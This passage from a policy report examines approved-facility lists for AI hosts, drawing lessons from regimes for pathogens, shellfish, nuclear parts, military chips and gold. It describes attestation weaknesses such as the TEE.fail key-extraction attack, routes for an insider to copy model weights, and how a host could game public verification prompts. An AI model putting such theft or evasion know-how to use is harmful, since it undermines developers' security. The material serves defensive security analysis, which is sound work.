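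Attestation usually goes with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside protected hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it wasn't ready for production in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checks depend partly on the server's main processor, so the customer has to trust that too. Commercial designs also don't cover physical attacks, in which somebody opens the machine.

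That exclusion is important when the potential attacker works in the data center. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a server's memory traffic with a home-made device costing under $1,000. They extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can produce a convincing report from a machine that has no protection. An assessor who relies on attestation therefore also needs to know who has physical access to the machines.

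### Testing the model itself

The best-documented output tests come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its Kimi models so that anyone can host them. Users complained that Kimi did worse on some hosts than on Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the complaints to users' settings but also reports widespread differences between hosts.

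Moonshot AI's first tool for checking hosts focused on tool calls, the structured requests by which a model asks other software to do something, such as search a database. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the tool for a general testing package, replays Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the model made a call and whether the call was in the right format. In the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's main service made 1,958 calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, about 13 percent fewer. All the calls from both services were valid.

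A gap like that doesn't necessarily mean the host is cheating. Moonshot expected similarity of only 73 percent or better from its own faster service, because the same model gives somewhat different answers each time. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. It advises using versions of Kimi with updated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the exact text a model reads. A host can fail the test because it downloaded a bad template from Moonshot.

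The later version, released alongside Kimi K2.6, has six checks. The first tests whether the host enforces the required settings, and a host must pass it before going on. Two others test how the model handles images, and another repeats the tool-call comparison. A fifth gives the model competition mathematics problems that need very long answers. Hosts compress, or "quantise", a model's weights to fit it onto fewer chips, and the resulting errors build up over a long answer but may not show in a short one. The last is a full programming test, which Moonshot has not released. Running everything took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours, which costs a few hundred dollars at ordinary rental rates.

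The mathematics test shows why the checks take so long. Kimi scores 98.4 percent on Moonshot's own service, averaged over 32 attempts at the 30 problems in a 2025 competition. If a host had compressed the weights and its true score were 96 percent, the gap would be 2.4 points. In a single attempt at the 30 problems, chance moves the score by about 2.3 points either way, so that gap could easily be luck. Over 32 attempts, or 960 answers, the chance variation shrinks to about 0.4 points, and the same gap is very unlikely to be luck.

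A dishonest host could still pass the test by recognising the prompts and sending only those to the proper model, which is easier because Moonshot's prompts are public. A tester could counter this by mixing private prompts into ordinary traffic, and the developer of a closed model could test the clouds that serve it in the same way. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard of hosts, which a large customer could turn into an approved list by refusing to buy from hosts below a certain score.

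### One criterion in Madrid

At the Madrid hall, where a small cloud firm runs 4,000 chips for an American developer, one criterion would require that no single employee can copy the model's weights, which fill two terabytes.

The firm starts by signing a statement that it meets the criterion, which gives the developer grounds to sue if the statement is false. The statement doesn't establish that the firm's managers know whether it is true. They may have forgotten, for example, that the remote maintenance contractor has an administrator account that can approve its own requests.

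A document audit could catch that. The assessor compares the policy, which requires two approvals for any access to the weights, with the list of accounts and finds the contractor on both sides of the approval. But suppose the account list shows no problem, and six of the past year's 600 access records had only one real approver. An assessor who checks 25 records at random has a 77 percent chance of seeing none of the six. If an engineer took the weights by a route that bypasses the approval system, there is no record to sample.

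During a site visit, an assessor can ask an engineer to use his ordinary account to copy a dummy file the size of the model's weights, first to an outside address and then to a disk plugged into a server. If he succeeds, the firm fails, however good its records are. If he doesn't, the assessor has learned only that he couldn't do it that day with the methods he was willing to show her. The result also doesn't cover people who weren't tested, such as a contractor in another country. During the visit, the assessor may also find equipment missing from the firm's documents, such as a backup server in the landlord's cable room.

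Attestation can block the most direct route, which is copying the weights file. The firm stores the weights only in encrypted form, and a separate key service releases the key only to a machine whose signed report matches the approved software. An engineer who copies the file gets two terabytes of unreadable data. If the approved software has no command for exporting the weights, his administrator's password won't let him get them from a running machine either. The assessor then has to examine the key service. If one person can change its list of approved software, that person can approve a program that writes out the weights, and the firm fails the criterion even if every chip reports correctly. Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler weakness that current designs don't prevent, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. The chips' reports also don't cover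 the developer's own copy in California.

Tests of the model's output establish nothing here, because the original goes on answering in exactly the same way after somebody has copied it.

The assessor has only partial answers, mainly because the criterion requires proving a negative for every route. A listing body could choose a criterion that is easier to prove, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave the hall. Suppose the hall produces a million tokens (word fragments) a second for its users, at about four bytes each. That needs 32 megabits a second. Copying the weights over an uncapped 10-gigabit line would take 27 minutes. With the connection capped at 50 megabits a second, it would take nearly four days even if the thief used the whole connection, and customers would notice because they would get no answers.

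RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave a hall. Some called them incredibly useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Each view makes sense for some halls. A busier site needs a higher cap, which lets a thief take more data, and a hall that trains a model jointly with a site in another city could hardly work under any cap. Where a cap is practical, an inspector can measure it in an afternoon and repeat the test unannounced. With a cap in place, a thief would have to carry a disk past the guard, and an inspector can test that too.

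## Approved-facility lists in other sectors

BIS's scheme for data centres left no track record, but other industries have kept lists of approved laboratories, factories and dealers for decades, and auditors have examined some of the failures in detail.

### Dangerous pathogens

An American laboratory must register with the government before it can possess, use or transfer anthrax, Ebola virus or any other "select agent". These are germs and toxins that officials consider a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the Federal Select Agent Program jointly with APHIS, an inspection service in the Department of Agriculture that handles threats to animals and plants, while the CDC handles threats to people. The programme had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024, down from 276 at the end of 2016.

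An entry approves an institution only for the germs, rooms, people and work specified in its certificate, and the institution needs approval to change any of these. The programme approved 960 such changes in 2024, about four per institution, more than half of which revised the description of the work. The FBI runs a records check on each person who will have access. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance, and 18 had been refused it that year. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a certificate lasts at most three years.

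Even between registered laboratories, each transfer of a sample needs advance approval, so the government vets the recipient and then the transaction. This is practical because there are so few transfers (the programme approved 231 in 2024). The law also keeps the names and addresses of registered laboratories out of public view, whereas BIS publishes its entries for chip sellers to look up.

Inspectors visit before a laboratory can register, again before it renews, and at other times with or without notice. They made 196 inspections in 2024. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary for 2025, a laboratory waited 19 business days on average for the final report. One of the seven institutions that the programme admitted to its list in 2024 had applied in 2019, though the applicant may have caused part of the delay.

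In May 2015 a private company found live anthrax spores in a sample that the US Army had shipped as dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, a registered military site in Utah that killed spores with gamma radiation so that other laboratories could use them to develop defences. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) reports that Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004, tested each one for survivors and issued it a "death certificate". When the laboratory retested the 33 batches it still had with a new CDC method, 17 contained live spores. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors from 2004 to 2015.

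Inspectors had visited Dugway throughout. The Army found that they came only every two or three years, and that laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and cut back their work with select agents during them. The inspectors read written procedures and checked the state of the building, but they didn't review how the laboratory made its product, which was the source of the problem.

The boundary of the list made things worse. Dead spores fell outside the rules, so unregistered laboratories could receive them. But it was Dugway's own test that decided whether a batch was dead, and the test couldn't establish what the rule required. A single live spore was enough to bring a sample under the rules, and the only way to prove that a batch contained none was to use up the whole batch in testing. Suppose that a batch contains 10 live spores and the laboratory tests 5 percent of it.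 The chance that all 10 are in the untested part is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. The Army recommended that the government consider exempting amounts too small to infect anyone, which a laboratory could actually check. (The cap on a data centre's outgoing connection is a similar compromise.)

Investigators differed over the staff's conduct. A Pentagon review in July 2015 concluded that staff appeared to have followed their protocols, but that these were deficient, Inside Defense reported at the time. In December the Army found the same gaps in the science, but also a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, and evidence that some employees had manipulated the records that certified spores as dead. The Army couldn't attribute the shipments to any one failure.

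CDC suspended Dugway's registration at the end of August 2015, three months after the discovery. By then the Army's investigators had found contamination outside the laboratory's sealed work areas, and CDC had inspected the site again. The Defense Department kept its ban on shipping inactivated anthrax until the summer of 2017.

Other laboratories had made the same mistake. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found 21 incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which a laboratory had not completely killed a germ. The programme had known of only 10, partly because its reporting forms had no question about such failures. It had also referred some laboratories for enforcement but had not referred two at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CDC. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) identified an underlying conflict of interest in CDC and APHIS overseeing some of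 their own laboratories. Since December 2017 each agency has led the inspections of the other's laboratories. The programme now also schedules inspections by risk, based on each institution's size, germs and past violations.

The programme reports that work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no illness among the public. This is good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about theft, because a missing vial does no harm until somebody uses it. Laboratories can also lose track of what they have. In 2014 a federal scientist found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom near Washington, and the Federal Register (2024) carried a proposal to make laboratories report such discoveries.

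This regime has the most to offer an AI list, because a stolen copy of a model's weights can be duplicated without limit, much as a tiny sample of a pathogen can be grown into a large supply. Registering the people and rooms as well as the institution would suit a host that holds valuable weights. Approving each transfer would also suit it, since developers don't often move a frontier model to a new host. The Dugway mistake could also happen at a data centre. If a host wipes old disks, certifies them as blank and sells them, any weights left on them leave the approved site with no check beyond the host's own certification.

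This pace would be too slow for AI hosting. Four changes a year is very few for a host, and a company with a hall full of idle chips can't wait years for permission as a laboratory can.

### Shellfish

Oysters filter the water they grow in, and many people eat them raw. In the winter of 1924–25, oysters from sewage-polluted water caused a typhoid outbreak that killed about 150 Americans. State and federal officials responded with what became the National Shellfish Sanitation Program, which governs the sale of oysters, clams and mussels across state lines.

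Under the programme, state officials inspect dealers and certify that they meet the common standards. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates the states' controls and publishes the certified dealers' names in a monthly list, the *Interstate Certified Shellfish Shippers List*. The list probably has well over a thousand entries, each for a dealer at a stated location.

Much of the pressure falls on buyers. The FDA's model Food Code, which most states have adopted in some version, requires restaurants and shops to buy out-of-state shellfish from listed dealers. Dealers who sell only within their own state don't need to be on the national list. North Carolina certifies these dealers separately and allows them to sell only within the state, according to Alamance County.

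State officials look for sewage outlets along the shore, test water samples for faecal bacteria and close harvest areas that fail. They also patrol closed waters to deter illegal harvesting, according to the FDA. They inspect dealers at least twice a year, and more often where workers open the shells. Every container carries a tag with the dealer's number and the place and date of harvest, and a restaurant keeps the tag for 90 days after selling the last of the shellfish. If diners fall ill, officials can use the tag to find where the shellfish were harvested and close that area.

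Foreign dealers can join the list if their government's controls satisfy the FDA. In June 2022 the list included dealers certified by the authorities of Canada, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Spain and the Netherlands, according to an archived copy of the FDA's *Interstate Certified Shellfish Shippers List*. Korea had lost its place in 2012, when the FDA reviewed its controls, found that officials were not keeping sewage out of the growing waters and detected norovirus there. The FDA removed every Korean dealer on May 1, whether or not that dealer had failed an inspection, and asked American shops and restaurants to stop selling Korean shellfish.

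The FDA can therefore supervise a large list by checking a few dozen authorities, but a careful dealer loses its place when its government regulates poorly. An international list of AI hosts would involve the same trade-off. A Spanish regulator could inspect the Madrid hall far more easily than an American official could, and a foreign government could decide whether to trust that regulator. The foreign government would then have to be willing to drop all of Spain's hosts at once. The FDA could drop all of Korea's dealers partly because Americans had plenty of other sources of oysters.

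The tag is also worth adopting for model weights. A host could attach a record to each copy, showing who made it, where and when, to give investigators a starting point after a leak. This would help only with recorded copies, which would not include any that a thief made.

Sewage is much easier to police than theft, though, because water samples measure the danger directly and illness shows up within hours or weeks. Even so, the programme's original criteria missed some *Vibrio* bacteria, which can kill people with liver disease and live naturally in warm, clean seawater. Closing polluted areas does nothing about them, so officials had to add rules on how quickly harvesters must chill their catch.

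### Nuclear parts

When the owner of an American nuclear plant buys a valve that the plant needs to prevent an accident or limit its effects, the purchase falls under Appendix B, a set of 18 quality criteria that federal regulators adopted in 1970. The owner has to evaluate the supplier before buying and examine the valve on delivery.

Each power company keeps its own list of qualified suppliers, and there is no national list. The lists vary in length. An entry normally names a supplier's plant and the products the company may buy from it. The supplier must have its own quality programme that meets Appendix B, with controlled drawings, calibrated instruments and records of every test. Federal law also requires it to report any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard.

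Customers audit these suppliers about every three years. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, so without cooperation a valve maker might spend much of its time hosting auditors. Since 1989 the companies that run the reactors have shared the work through the Nuclear Procurement Issues Committee (NUPIC). One company leads each audit, with team members from several others, and all the member companies can use the report. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) observe some of these audits and inspect some suppliers themselves.

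The NRC doesn't approve suppliers, and a joint audit doesn't relieve the buyer of responsibility. Appendix B lets a company delegate the work of its quality programme but states that the company "shall retain responsibility". Each company must therefore check that the audit covered what it is buying. For example, a company ordering control software can't rely on an audit that covered only pump casings from the same factory.

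A company can also buy a part from a supplier that has no nuclear quality programme. The buyer's engineers work out which characteristics the part needs to do its safety job, such as the hardness of the steel or the current at which a breaker trips, and verify them. They may test the part, inspect the factory's controls over those characteristics, or watch the part being made. The industry calls this "commercial-grade dedication". It became more important as manufacturers found the market too small to pay for their nuclear quality programmes and dropped them. In 1989 the NRC accepted an industry guide to the method, but warned companies against relying on a supplier's good record alone.

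The worst recent failure was at Creusot Forge in France, which makes very large steel parts for reactors and had been inspected by its customers for decades. In May 2016 the French nuclear regulator announced that the files of about 400 parts made since 1965 contained inconsistencies, alterations or omissions. About 50 of those parts were thought to be in French reactors, and the forge had also supplied American plants. The files had looked acceptable to people who read them. The forge's owner, Areva, found the problem in a review that followed measurements showing too much carbon in the steel of a new reactor vessel.

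Problems also get past the American system. In 2022 the NRC's inspector general reported that there were counterfeit or fraudulent parts in operating plants. Nobody knew how many, because the NRC doesn't usually require companies to track them.

AI developers could copy the joint audit fairly easily. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models through Microsoft's cloud, and there is little sense in each sending its own team to inspect the same physical security. They would have to be careful about competition law and about what each learned of the other's set-up, but the power companies have managed something similar for more than 35 years. The buyer's continuing responsibility also carries over well in principle, but in practice it depends on a regulator. The NRC can shut down a reactor if its owner was careless about parts, and no American agency has that kind of power over an AI developer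 that chose its hosts carelessly.

Hosting is also harder to test than equipment such as a valve or a breaker, because a data centre's service changes while the customer is using it. A breaker that passes a bench test will probably behave the same way next year.

### Military chips

The US Defense Department worries that a chip factory might tamper with a chip meant for a missile, or pass its design to an enemy. In 2003 it began a programme to buy sensitive chips from a factory it trusted, and later extended the programme to designers, packagers and test laboratories. An office called the Defense Microelectronics Activity decides who qualifies. The list has had roughly 80 suppliers in recent years, most of which cannot make a chip from start to finish.

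Each entry covers a supplier's facility for a particular stage of the work. The supplier needs security clearances for the facility and key staff, and must show an unbroken chain of custody, with someone accountable for the chip at every step. Officials inspect the facility against these requirements and re-inspect it periodically. Since 2012 the department has required its most important systems to use listed suppliers for chips designed specially for military use. The rule does not cover ordinary commercial chips, although weapons contain many of them. In a 2012 investigation, the Senate Armed Services Committee found about 1,800 suspected cases of counterfeit parts in the military supply chain, mostly involving commercial electronics.

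For over a decade the department got its most advanced listed chips from one company, IBM. IBM was losing money on its factories, and in 2015 it paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them. GlobalFoundries belonged to an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. The department approved the plants again under their new owner, but GAO told Congress that year that the department's future access to leading-edge chips was uncertain.

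In 2018, GlobalFoundries gave up developing the next generation of chips because it was too expensive. After that, no factory on the list could make the most advanced chips. The companies that could were mainly in Taiwan and South Korea, and they had little reason to rearrange their factories for the military, which accounted for around 1 percent of the world's chip purchases.

Around 2020 the department's research officials began to promote a different approach, called "zero trust" and "quantifiable assurance". They wanted to assume that any factory might be compromised, and to collect evidence about the chips themselves. Engineers can compare a finished chip with its design, for example by stripping a sample layer by layer and photographing it under an electron microscope. They can also make part of the circuit unusable until someone enters a secret key after manufacture, so that the factory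 never has a working chip.

The photographs work better against some attacks than others. If someone alters the masks, the stencils that print the circuit, every chip in the batch has the same flaw, and a handful of samples can reveal it. If someone swaps ten chips out of 10,000 on the way to the customer, a test of 20 random samples has a 98 percent chance of missing them all. The test also destroys the chips it examines. The department therefore still uses approved facilities. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for a "Secure Enclave" to make advanced chips in the United States for the military.

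An AI list could easily end up like the military's. A list of SL4 hosts would already have the same problem, and developers would either train elsewhere or ask for exemptions that officials would find hard to refuse. But AI developers spend enormous sums on computing power, so cloud companies have a stronger reason to meet developers' requirements than Taiwanese factories had to meet the Pentagon's. Whether cloud companies would also meet a government's requirements depends on what the government controls, such as the supply of chips.

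For AI hosting, hardware attestation is a partial equivalent of checking the product instead of the facility. But a military buyer can take the chip away and study it, while a developer's model stays in the host's building as long as the host is serving it.

### Gold

The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA), the trade body for London's precious-metals market, keeps the Good Delivery List of refiners whose bars the market will accept without a new test. It names about 65 gold refiners and somewhat more silver refiners. Someone who owes gold in London can settle the debt with any listed refiner's bar if it contains between 350 and 430 troy ounces of gold and is at least 99.5 percent pure. An unlisted bar may be just as pure, but its owner will probably have to accept a lower price or pay a listed refiner to melt it down. No law requires anyone to use the list, but exchanges and central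 banks elsewhere use it too, so the LBMA's decisions affect the whole market, much as card companies' security rules bind shops that have never dealt with them directly.

To get on the LBMA's list, a gold refiner must have been refining for at least three years, produce at least 10 tonnes a year and have a net worth of £15 million or more. It must then pass two tests. The LBMA sends samples of the refiner's gold to independent referees, and the refiner measures samples whose purity the LBMA already knows. The second test matters because refiners stamp the purity on their own bars, and even an honest refiner can't do that accurately with poor instruments. Since 2004 the LBMA has rechecked every refiner's measurements about every three years.

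The referees are large refiners on the list, so competitors judge one another. This seems to work for purity, where another laboratory can repeat a measurement and expose a biased referee. It would be more worrying for AI hosts, since a rival that inspects a host's network learns information it could use.

A purity test doesn't show where gold came from. Since 2012 the LBMA has also required an outside audit each year of how a refiner checks its sources, to keep out gold that finances wars or launders money. Sources have been harder to check than purity. In 2017 American prosecutors charged employees of NTR Metals, a Miami gold dealer, over a scheme to launder money through billions of dollars' worth of gold from South America. Its parent company, Elemetal, was a listed refiner, and the LBMA suspended it after the case became public. Elemetal's gold was pure enough, but in 2018 the company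 pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering.

In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, the LBMA suspended all six Russian refiners on the list. It acted because Western governments were imposing sanctions, although none of the refiners had failed a purity test. Bars made before the suspension kept their approved status, so London banks holding them lost nothing. This made the decision much easier, and the market adjusted quickly.

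Russian gold was still sold abroad. Reuters reported in 2023, using Russian customs records, that the United Arab Emirates had imported about 76 tonnes of it in the year after the invasion, up from little more than a tonne in 2021. The suspension shut the refiners out of one market, and they moved to others with different rules. A private or national list of AI hosts would presumably have the same limit.

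The exception for old bars is a poor model for hosting. A bar stays just as pure after its refiner leaves the list, but when a listing body suspends a host, the weights already on the host's machines remain as exposed as before, and the developer has to move them or shut the service down. The Elemetal case is a closer parallel, because a host can also meet the security requirements and fail the ones concerning its customers.

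### The five lists compared

| List | Size | What an entry covers | Who approves it | Without an entry | Failure or setback | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Select agents | 230 institutions | Named people, rooms, germs and work | CDC and APHIS | Possession is illegal | Live anthrax sent out as dead, 2004 to 2015 | A customer tested the product |
| Shellfish | Probably over 1,000 dealers | A dealer at one location | States and foreign authorities, with FDA publishing | No sales across state lines | Polluted growing waters in Korea, 2012 | FDA reviewed Korea's controls |
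| Nuclear parts | Each company has its own list | Certain products from one plant | The power company | The buyer must verify the part itself | Altered files at Creusot Forge, 2016 | A steel defect prompted a review |
| Military chips | Roughly 80 suppliers | One stage of work at a facility | Defense Microelectronics Activity | No custom chips for key systems | No listed factory for the most advanced chips, 2018 | The only leading supplier gave up |
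| Gold | About 65 refiners | A refiner's bars | LBMA | Bars sell at a discount | Money laundering at a listed refiner's subsidiary, 2017 | Prosecutors brought charges |

Two features seem to separate the lists with better results from those with worse ones, but five lists are very few to generalise from, and nobody has run the same industry with and without a list to compare the results.

One factor in the reliability of an approved-facility list is whether somebody outside the facility tests its products. The LBMA's list has been fairly reliable on purity, which referees measure, and less so on sourcing, where auditors mostly depend on documents. At Dugway, inspectors reviewed procedures for a decade without finding the fault in the vials, which was discovered by a customer who had a reason to check a small sample. Creusot's paperwork was accepted until somebody measured the steel. This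 evidence is biased, because a regime that tests products will discover more failures than one that doesn't, and can look worse as a result. The Defense Department's list has no famous case of a tampered chip, which may mean that its factories were honest or that few people checked.

It also matters whether the listing body can do without a supplier it removes. The LBMA could suspend six refiners in a day because dozens remained, and the FDA could drop a whole country's dealers. The Defense Department depended on one company for its best chips, so it had little choice but to approve the factories again when a foreign government's fund took them over. Dugway was the only Defense Department laboratory that produced and shipped select agents to outside customers on a large scale, and its customers had to do without or look elsewhere while the ban lasted.

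AI hosting does badly on both testing and removal. A customer can't detect a theft of weights by testing the model, and the nearest substitute is for an inspector to try to get data out of the facility. Chips are easier to check, since an outsider can at least confirm that they are where the host claims. A listing body could strike off the small firm in Madrid and few people would notice, but striking off Microsoft or Amazon would interrupt services for millions of users and several of the leading developers, as both companies know.

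## Updating the list, removing names and enforcing it

Suppose a listing body approves the small cloud firm in Madrid. Over the next year the firm will probably replace some network equipment, hire engineers and change contractors, and each change makes its entry a little less accurate. The listing body has to find out about these changes, and it needs a way to remove the firm that gives customers time to switch providers. American export officials have more experience of doing this with chip designers and chip factories than with data centres.

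### Provisional status

Most applicants for an approved list stay off it until officials decide, but BIS's list of approved chip designers admits some applicants before a decision. BIS created the list in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a few months after analysts found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

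Under that rule, a foundry has to presume that an advanced chip it ships is a controlled data-centre chip. One way to avoid this presumption is for the chip's designer to be "approved" by the End-User Review Committee, the group of departments that also handled applications for Data Center VEU. Another is for the designer to be "authorized", which at first required no decision. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*, a designer qualified if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries friendly to the United States, and agreed to supply certain information. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* adds that this meant new quarterly reports.

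The easy terms for authorized designers were to end on April 13, 2026. After that, a designer would also have to apply for full approval, and would lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. On April 7, BIS moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS explained that applicants needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

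A designer that applies on December 31 therefore stays authorized until June 29, 2027. If the committee hasn't decided by then, the designer loses its status even if it has done nothing wrong. Without a time limit, though, a company could stay on the list for years because of its address alone, and officials could put off a difficult decision indefinitely. It would be fairer to keep the limit but extend it when officials cause the delay.

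In November 2026 BIS made the rules much stricter for chip designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Until then a foundry could sometimes avoid the presumption by other routes, such as a statement about the characteristics of the finished chip. National Law Review reports that BIS closed two of these routes for designers in certain countries and required a licence for chips whose designer has neither status. Holland & Knight warn of immediate disruption for Israeli designers without approval. BIS released the rule on November 16 and it took effect on November 19, so Israeli companies that had planned to apply by the December deadline had three days' notice.

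### How long a lapse goes unnoticed

Inspectors have to return after approval, and a small model with invented numbers illustrates roughly how often. Let r be the rate at which sites fall out of compliance, T the number of years between inspections, and d the chance that an inspection finds an existing lapse.

A site that is compliant after one inspection is still compliant at the next with probability q = e<sup>−rT</sup>. Let p be the share of sites out of compliance just after a round of inspections. By the next round that share has grown to 1 − (1 − p)q, and the inspectors miss a fraction 1 − d of these lapses. Once the list has settled into a steady state, what they miss must equal p again, which gives

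p = (1 − d)(1 − q) / (1 − (1 − d)q)

The average share out of compliance over the whole period between inspections is then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) / (rT)

If r is 0.1, a site lapses about once in ten years of compliance, and the results are as follows.

| Time between inspections | Lapses that each inspection finds | Average share of sites out of compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | All | 4.8% |
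| One year | Half | 13.1% |
| Three years | All | 13.6% |
| Three years | Half | 31% |

The bottom row can be checked without the formula. A lapse begins, on average, about a year and a half before the next inspection. Each inspection misses half of lapses, so finding one takes two visits on average, which adds another three years. A typical site therefore spends ten years in compliance and then 4.5 years out of it, so it is out of compliance for 31 percent of each 14.5-year cycle. Three years is a common interval between inspections, including for nuclear suppliers and pathogen laboratories.

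The model assumes that lapses happen at random and at a constant rate, that nobody notices one between inspections, and that a site fixes a lapse as soon as inspectors find it. Its least realistic assumption is that each inspection has an independent chance of finding a lapse that earlier ones missed. At Dugway, the Army site that shipped live anthrax, inspectors overlooked the same process on every visit. If half of all lapses are of a kind that inspectors never look for, 39 percent of sites will have at least one such lapse after ten years, however often the inspectors come.

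In this model, frequent automatic checks work well even if they miss many lapses. A monthly check that finds only half of the lapses leaves 1.2 percent of sites out of compliance, compared with 4.8 percent for a perfect annual inspection. But this applies only to lapses that software can detect, such as a server with the wrong settings, and automatic checks will not catch a technician who has started taking bribes.

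### Reports, names and expiry dates

Between inspections, the listing body depends mostly on reports. Under the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and four other countries, sellers must send monthly reports that list the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review.

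A report is most useful when officials can compare it with another one. If sellers report delivering 5,000 chips to a company and the company reports having 4,600, officials should ask about the other 400. The comparison doesn't help if the company copies the sellers' figures, so officials still have to count some of the chips themselves.

Names on a list can go out of date. When BIS removed a chip factory in the Chinese city of Dalian from its VEU list in August 2025, the entry still named Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), although the South Korean chipmaker SK hynix had bought the factory from Intel earlier that year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix*. An old name on an approved list mostly hurts the company, since a cautious seller will refuse to ship to a buyer whose name doesn't match. A blacklisted company, however,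 can avoid the restrictions by changing its name until officials update the list, which is why BIS's Entity List includes aliases.

An expiry date removes stale entries without anyone having to make a case against the company. The entries for G42 and Core42 on the UAE list work this way. But a company that applies for renewal on time could still drop off the list because officials are slow. American law generally keeps a federal licence in force while an agency considers a timely renewal application, but Congress exempted export controls from that provision. The rules for a new list could include the same protection.

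### Suspension, removal and appeal

A listing body may receive a report of a serious problem before it can tell whether the report is true. It can suspend the provider while it investigates. Suspending a host could mean forbidding new customers and new models immediately while letting existing services continue under closer inspection. That is too lenient if the report is that somebody is copying weights, because developers would then need to remove their models from the machines at once.

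BIS's procedures make it easier to tighten restrictions on a company than to loosen them. The End-User Review Committee must agree unanimously to add a company to the VEU list, but can remove one by majority vote. For the Entity List, a majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. These rules favour caution, which is reasonable when the worry is a weapon or a stolen model, but they also let a single department keep an innocent company on the Entity List.

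A removed company has few ways to contest the decision. It can ask the committee to reconsider, but that means appealing to the officials who removed it. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or take comments before it removes a company, and Congress exempted most of BIS's export decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. Under a privately run list, the company would have only the remedies in its contract.

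### Samsung and SK hynix

BIS's Validated End-User programme began in June 2007 and covered, among others, foreign-owned chip factories in China. In 2008, GAO reported that the Commerce Department had no agreement with China that specifically covered how American officials would inspect the listed sites, which could limit its ability to confirm that companies used the equipment as intended. An approved list for hosts abroad would have the same weakness, because foreign inspectors can enter only if the local government lets them.

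The programme became far more important in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Samsung and SK hynix had large memory-chip factories there. BIS first gave them a temporary waiver and then, in 2023, expanded their VEU entries so they could keep receiving American equipment.

On August 29, 2025, BIS announced that it would remove both companies. The formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), gives no reason beyond the committee's decision. In a press release quoted by Export Compliance Daily, BIS called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" that let a few foreign companies make chips in China almost licence-free, while no American-owned factory could. It said removal would put the two companies "on par with their competitors". BIS did not accuse either company of misuse.

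The removal took effect on December 31, four months later. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but it did not intend to license anything that expanded their capacity or upgraded their technology. Reuters reported at the end of December that the US government had approved equipment shipments for all of 2026, so the companies would need new approval for 2027.

BIS expected the removal to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year and only 495 hours of paperwork. The uncertainty matters more than the paperwork. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so Samsung can't plan one around an approval that lasts twelve months. Data-centre hosts have the same problem on a smaller scale. A host that spends heavily on security to get on a list risks being removed later for reasons unrelated to security, and it will spend less if it thinks that risk is too high.

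### How much notice to give

Recent changes to American export lists gave companies very different amounts of time.

| Change | Notice |
| --- | --- |
| Samsung and SK hynix factories removed from the VEU list, 2025 | Four months |
| Data centres already serving Chinese companies on a large scale need a licence, 2026 | 90 days |
| Chip designers lose some alternatives to approval, 2026 | Three days |
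| Megaspeed added to the Entity List, 2026 | None |

Long notice makes sense for a change of policy, because the company is no more dangerous than it was the day before, but if officials suspect smuggling or theft, a warning gives the company time to move things. Most of the notice periods in the table fit this pattern. The three days given to chip designers don't, because BIS had not accused them of anything. BIS can also make a rule legally effective at once and set a later compliance date, as it did for several provisions of *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

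When a host is removed from the list, a model developer that uses it can move its weights more easily than it can restart its service elsewhere. The developer in the Madrid case has its own copy of the weights and could send it to another host in under half an hour. It would then have to find 4,000 free chips, set up its software, test the model and switch its users over, which could take weeks or months if chips are scarce. The old host also has to delete its copies of the weights, and nobody can prove that it has deleted all of them.

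### Checking where the chips are

Officials can enforce an approved list by visiting the sites on it, but visits are expensive and many chips never reach the address on the paperwork. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is the main argument for requiring chips to report their location.

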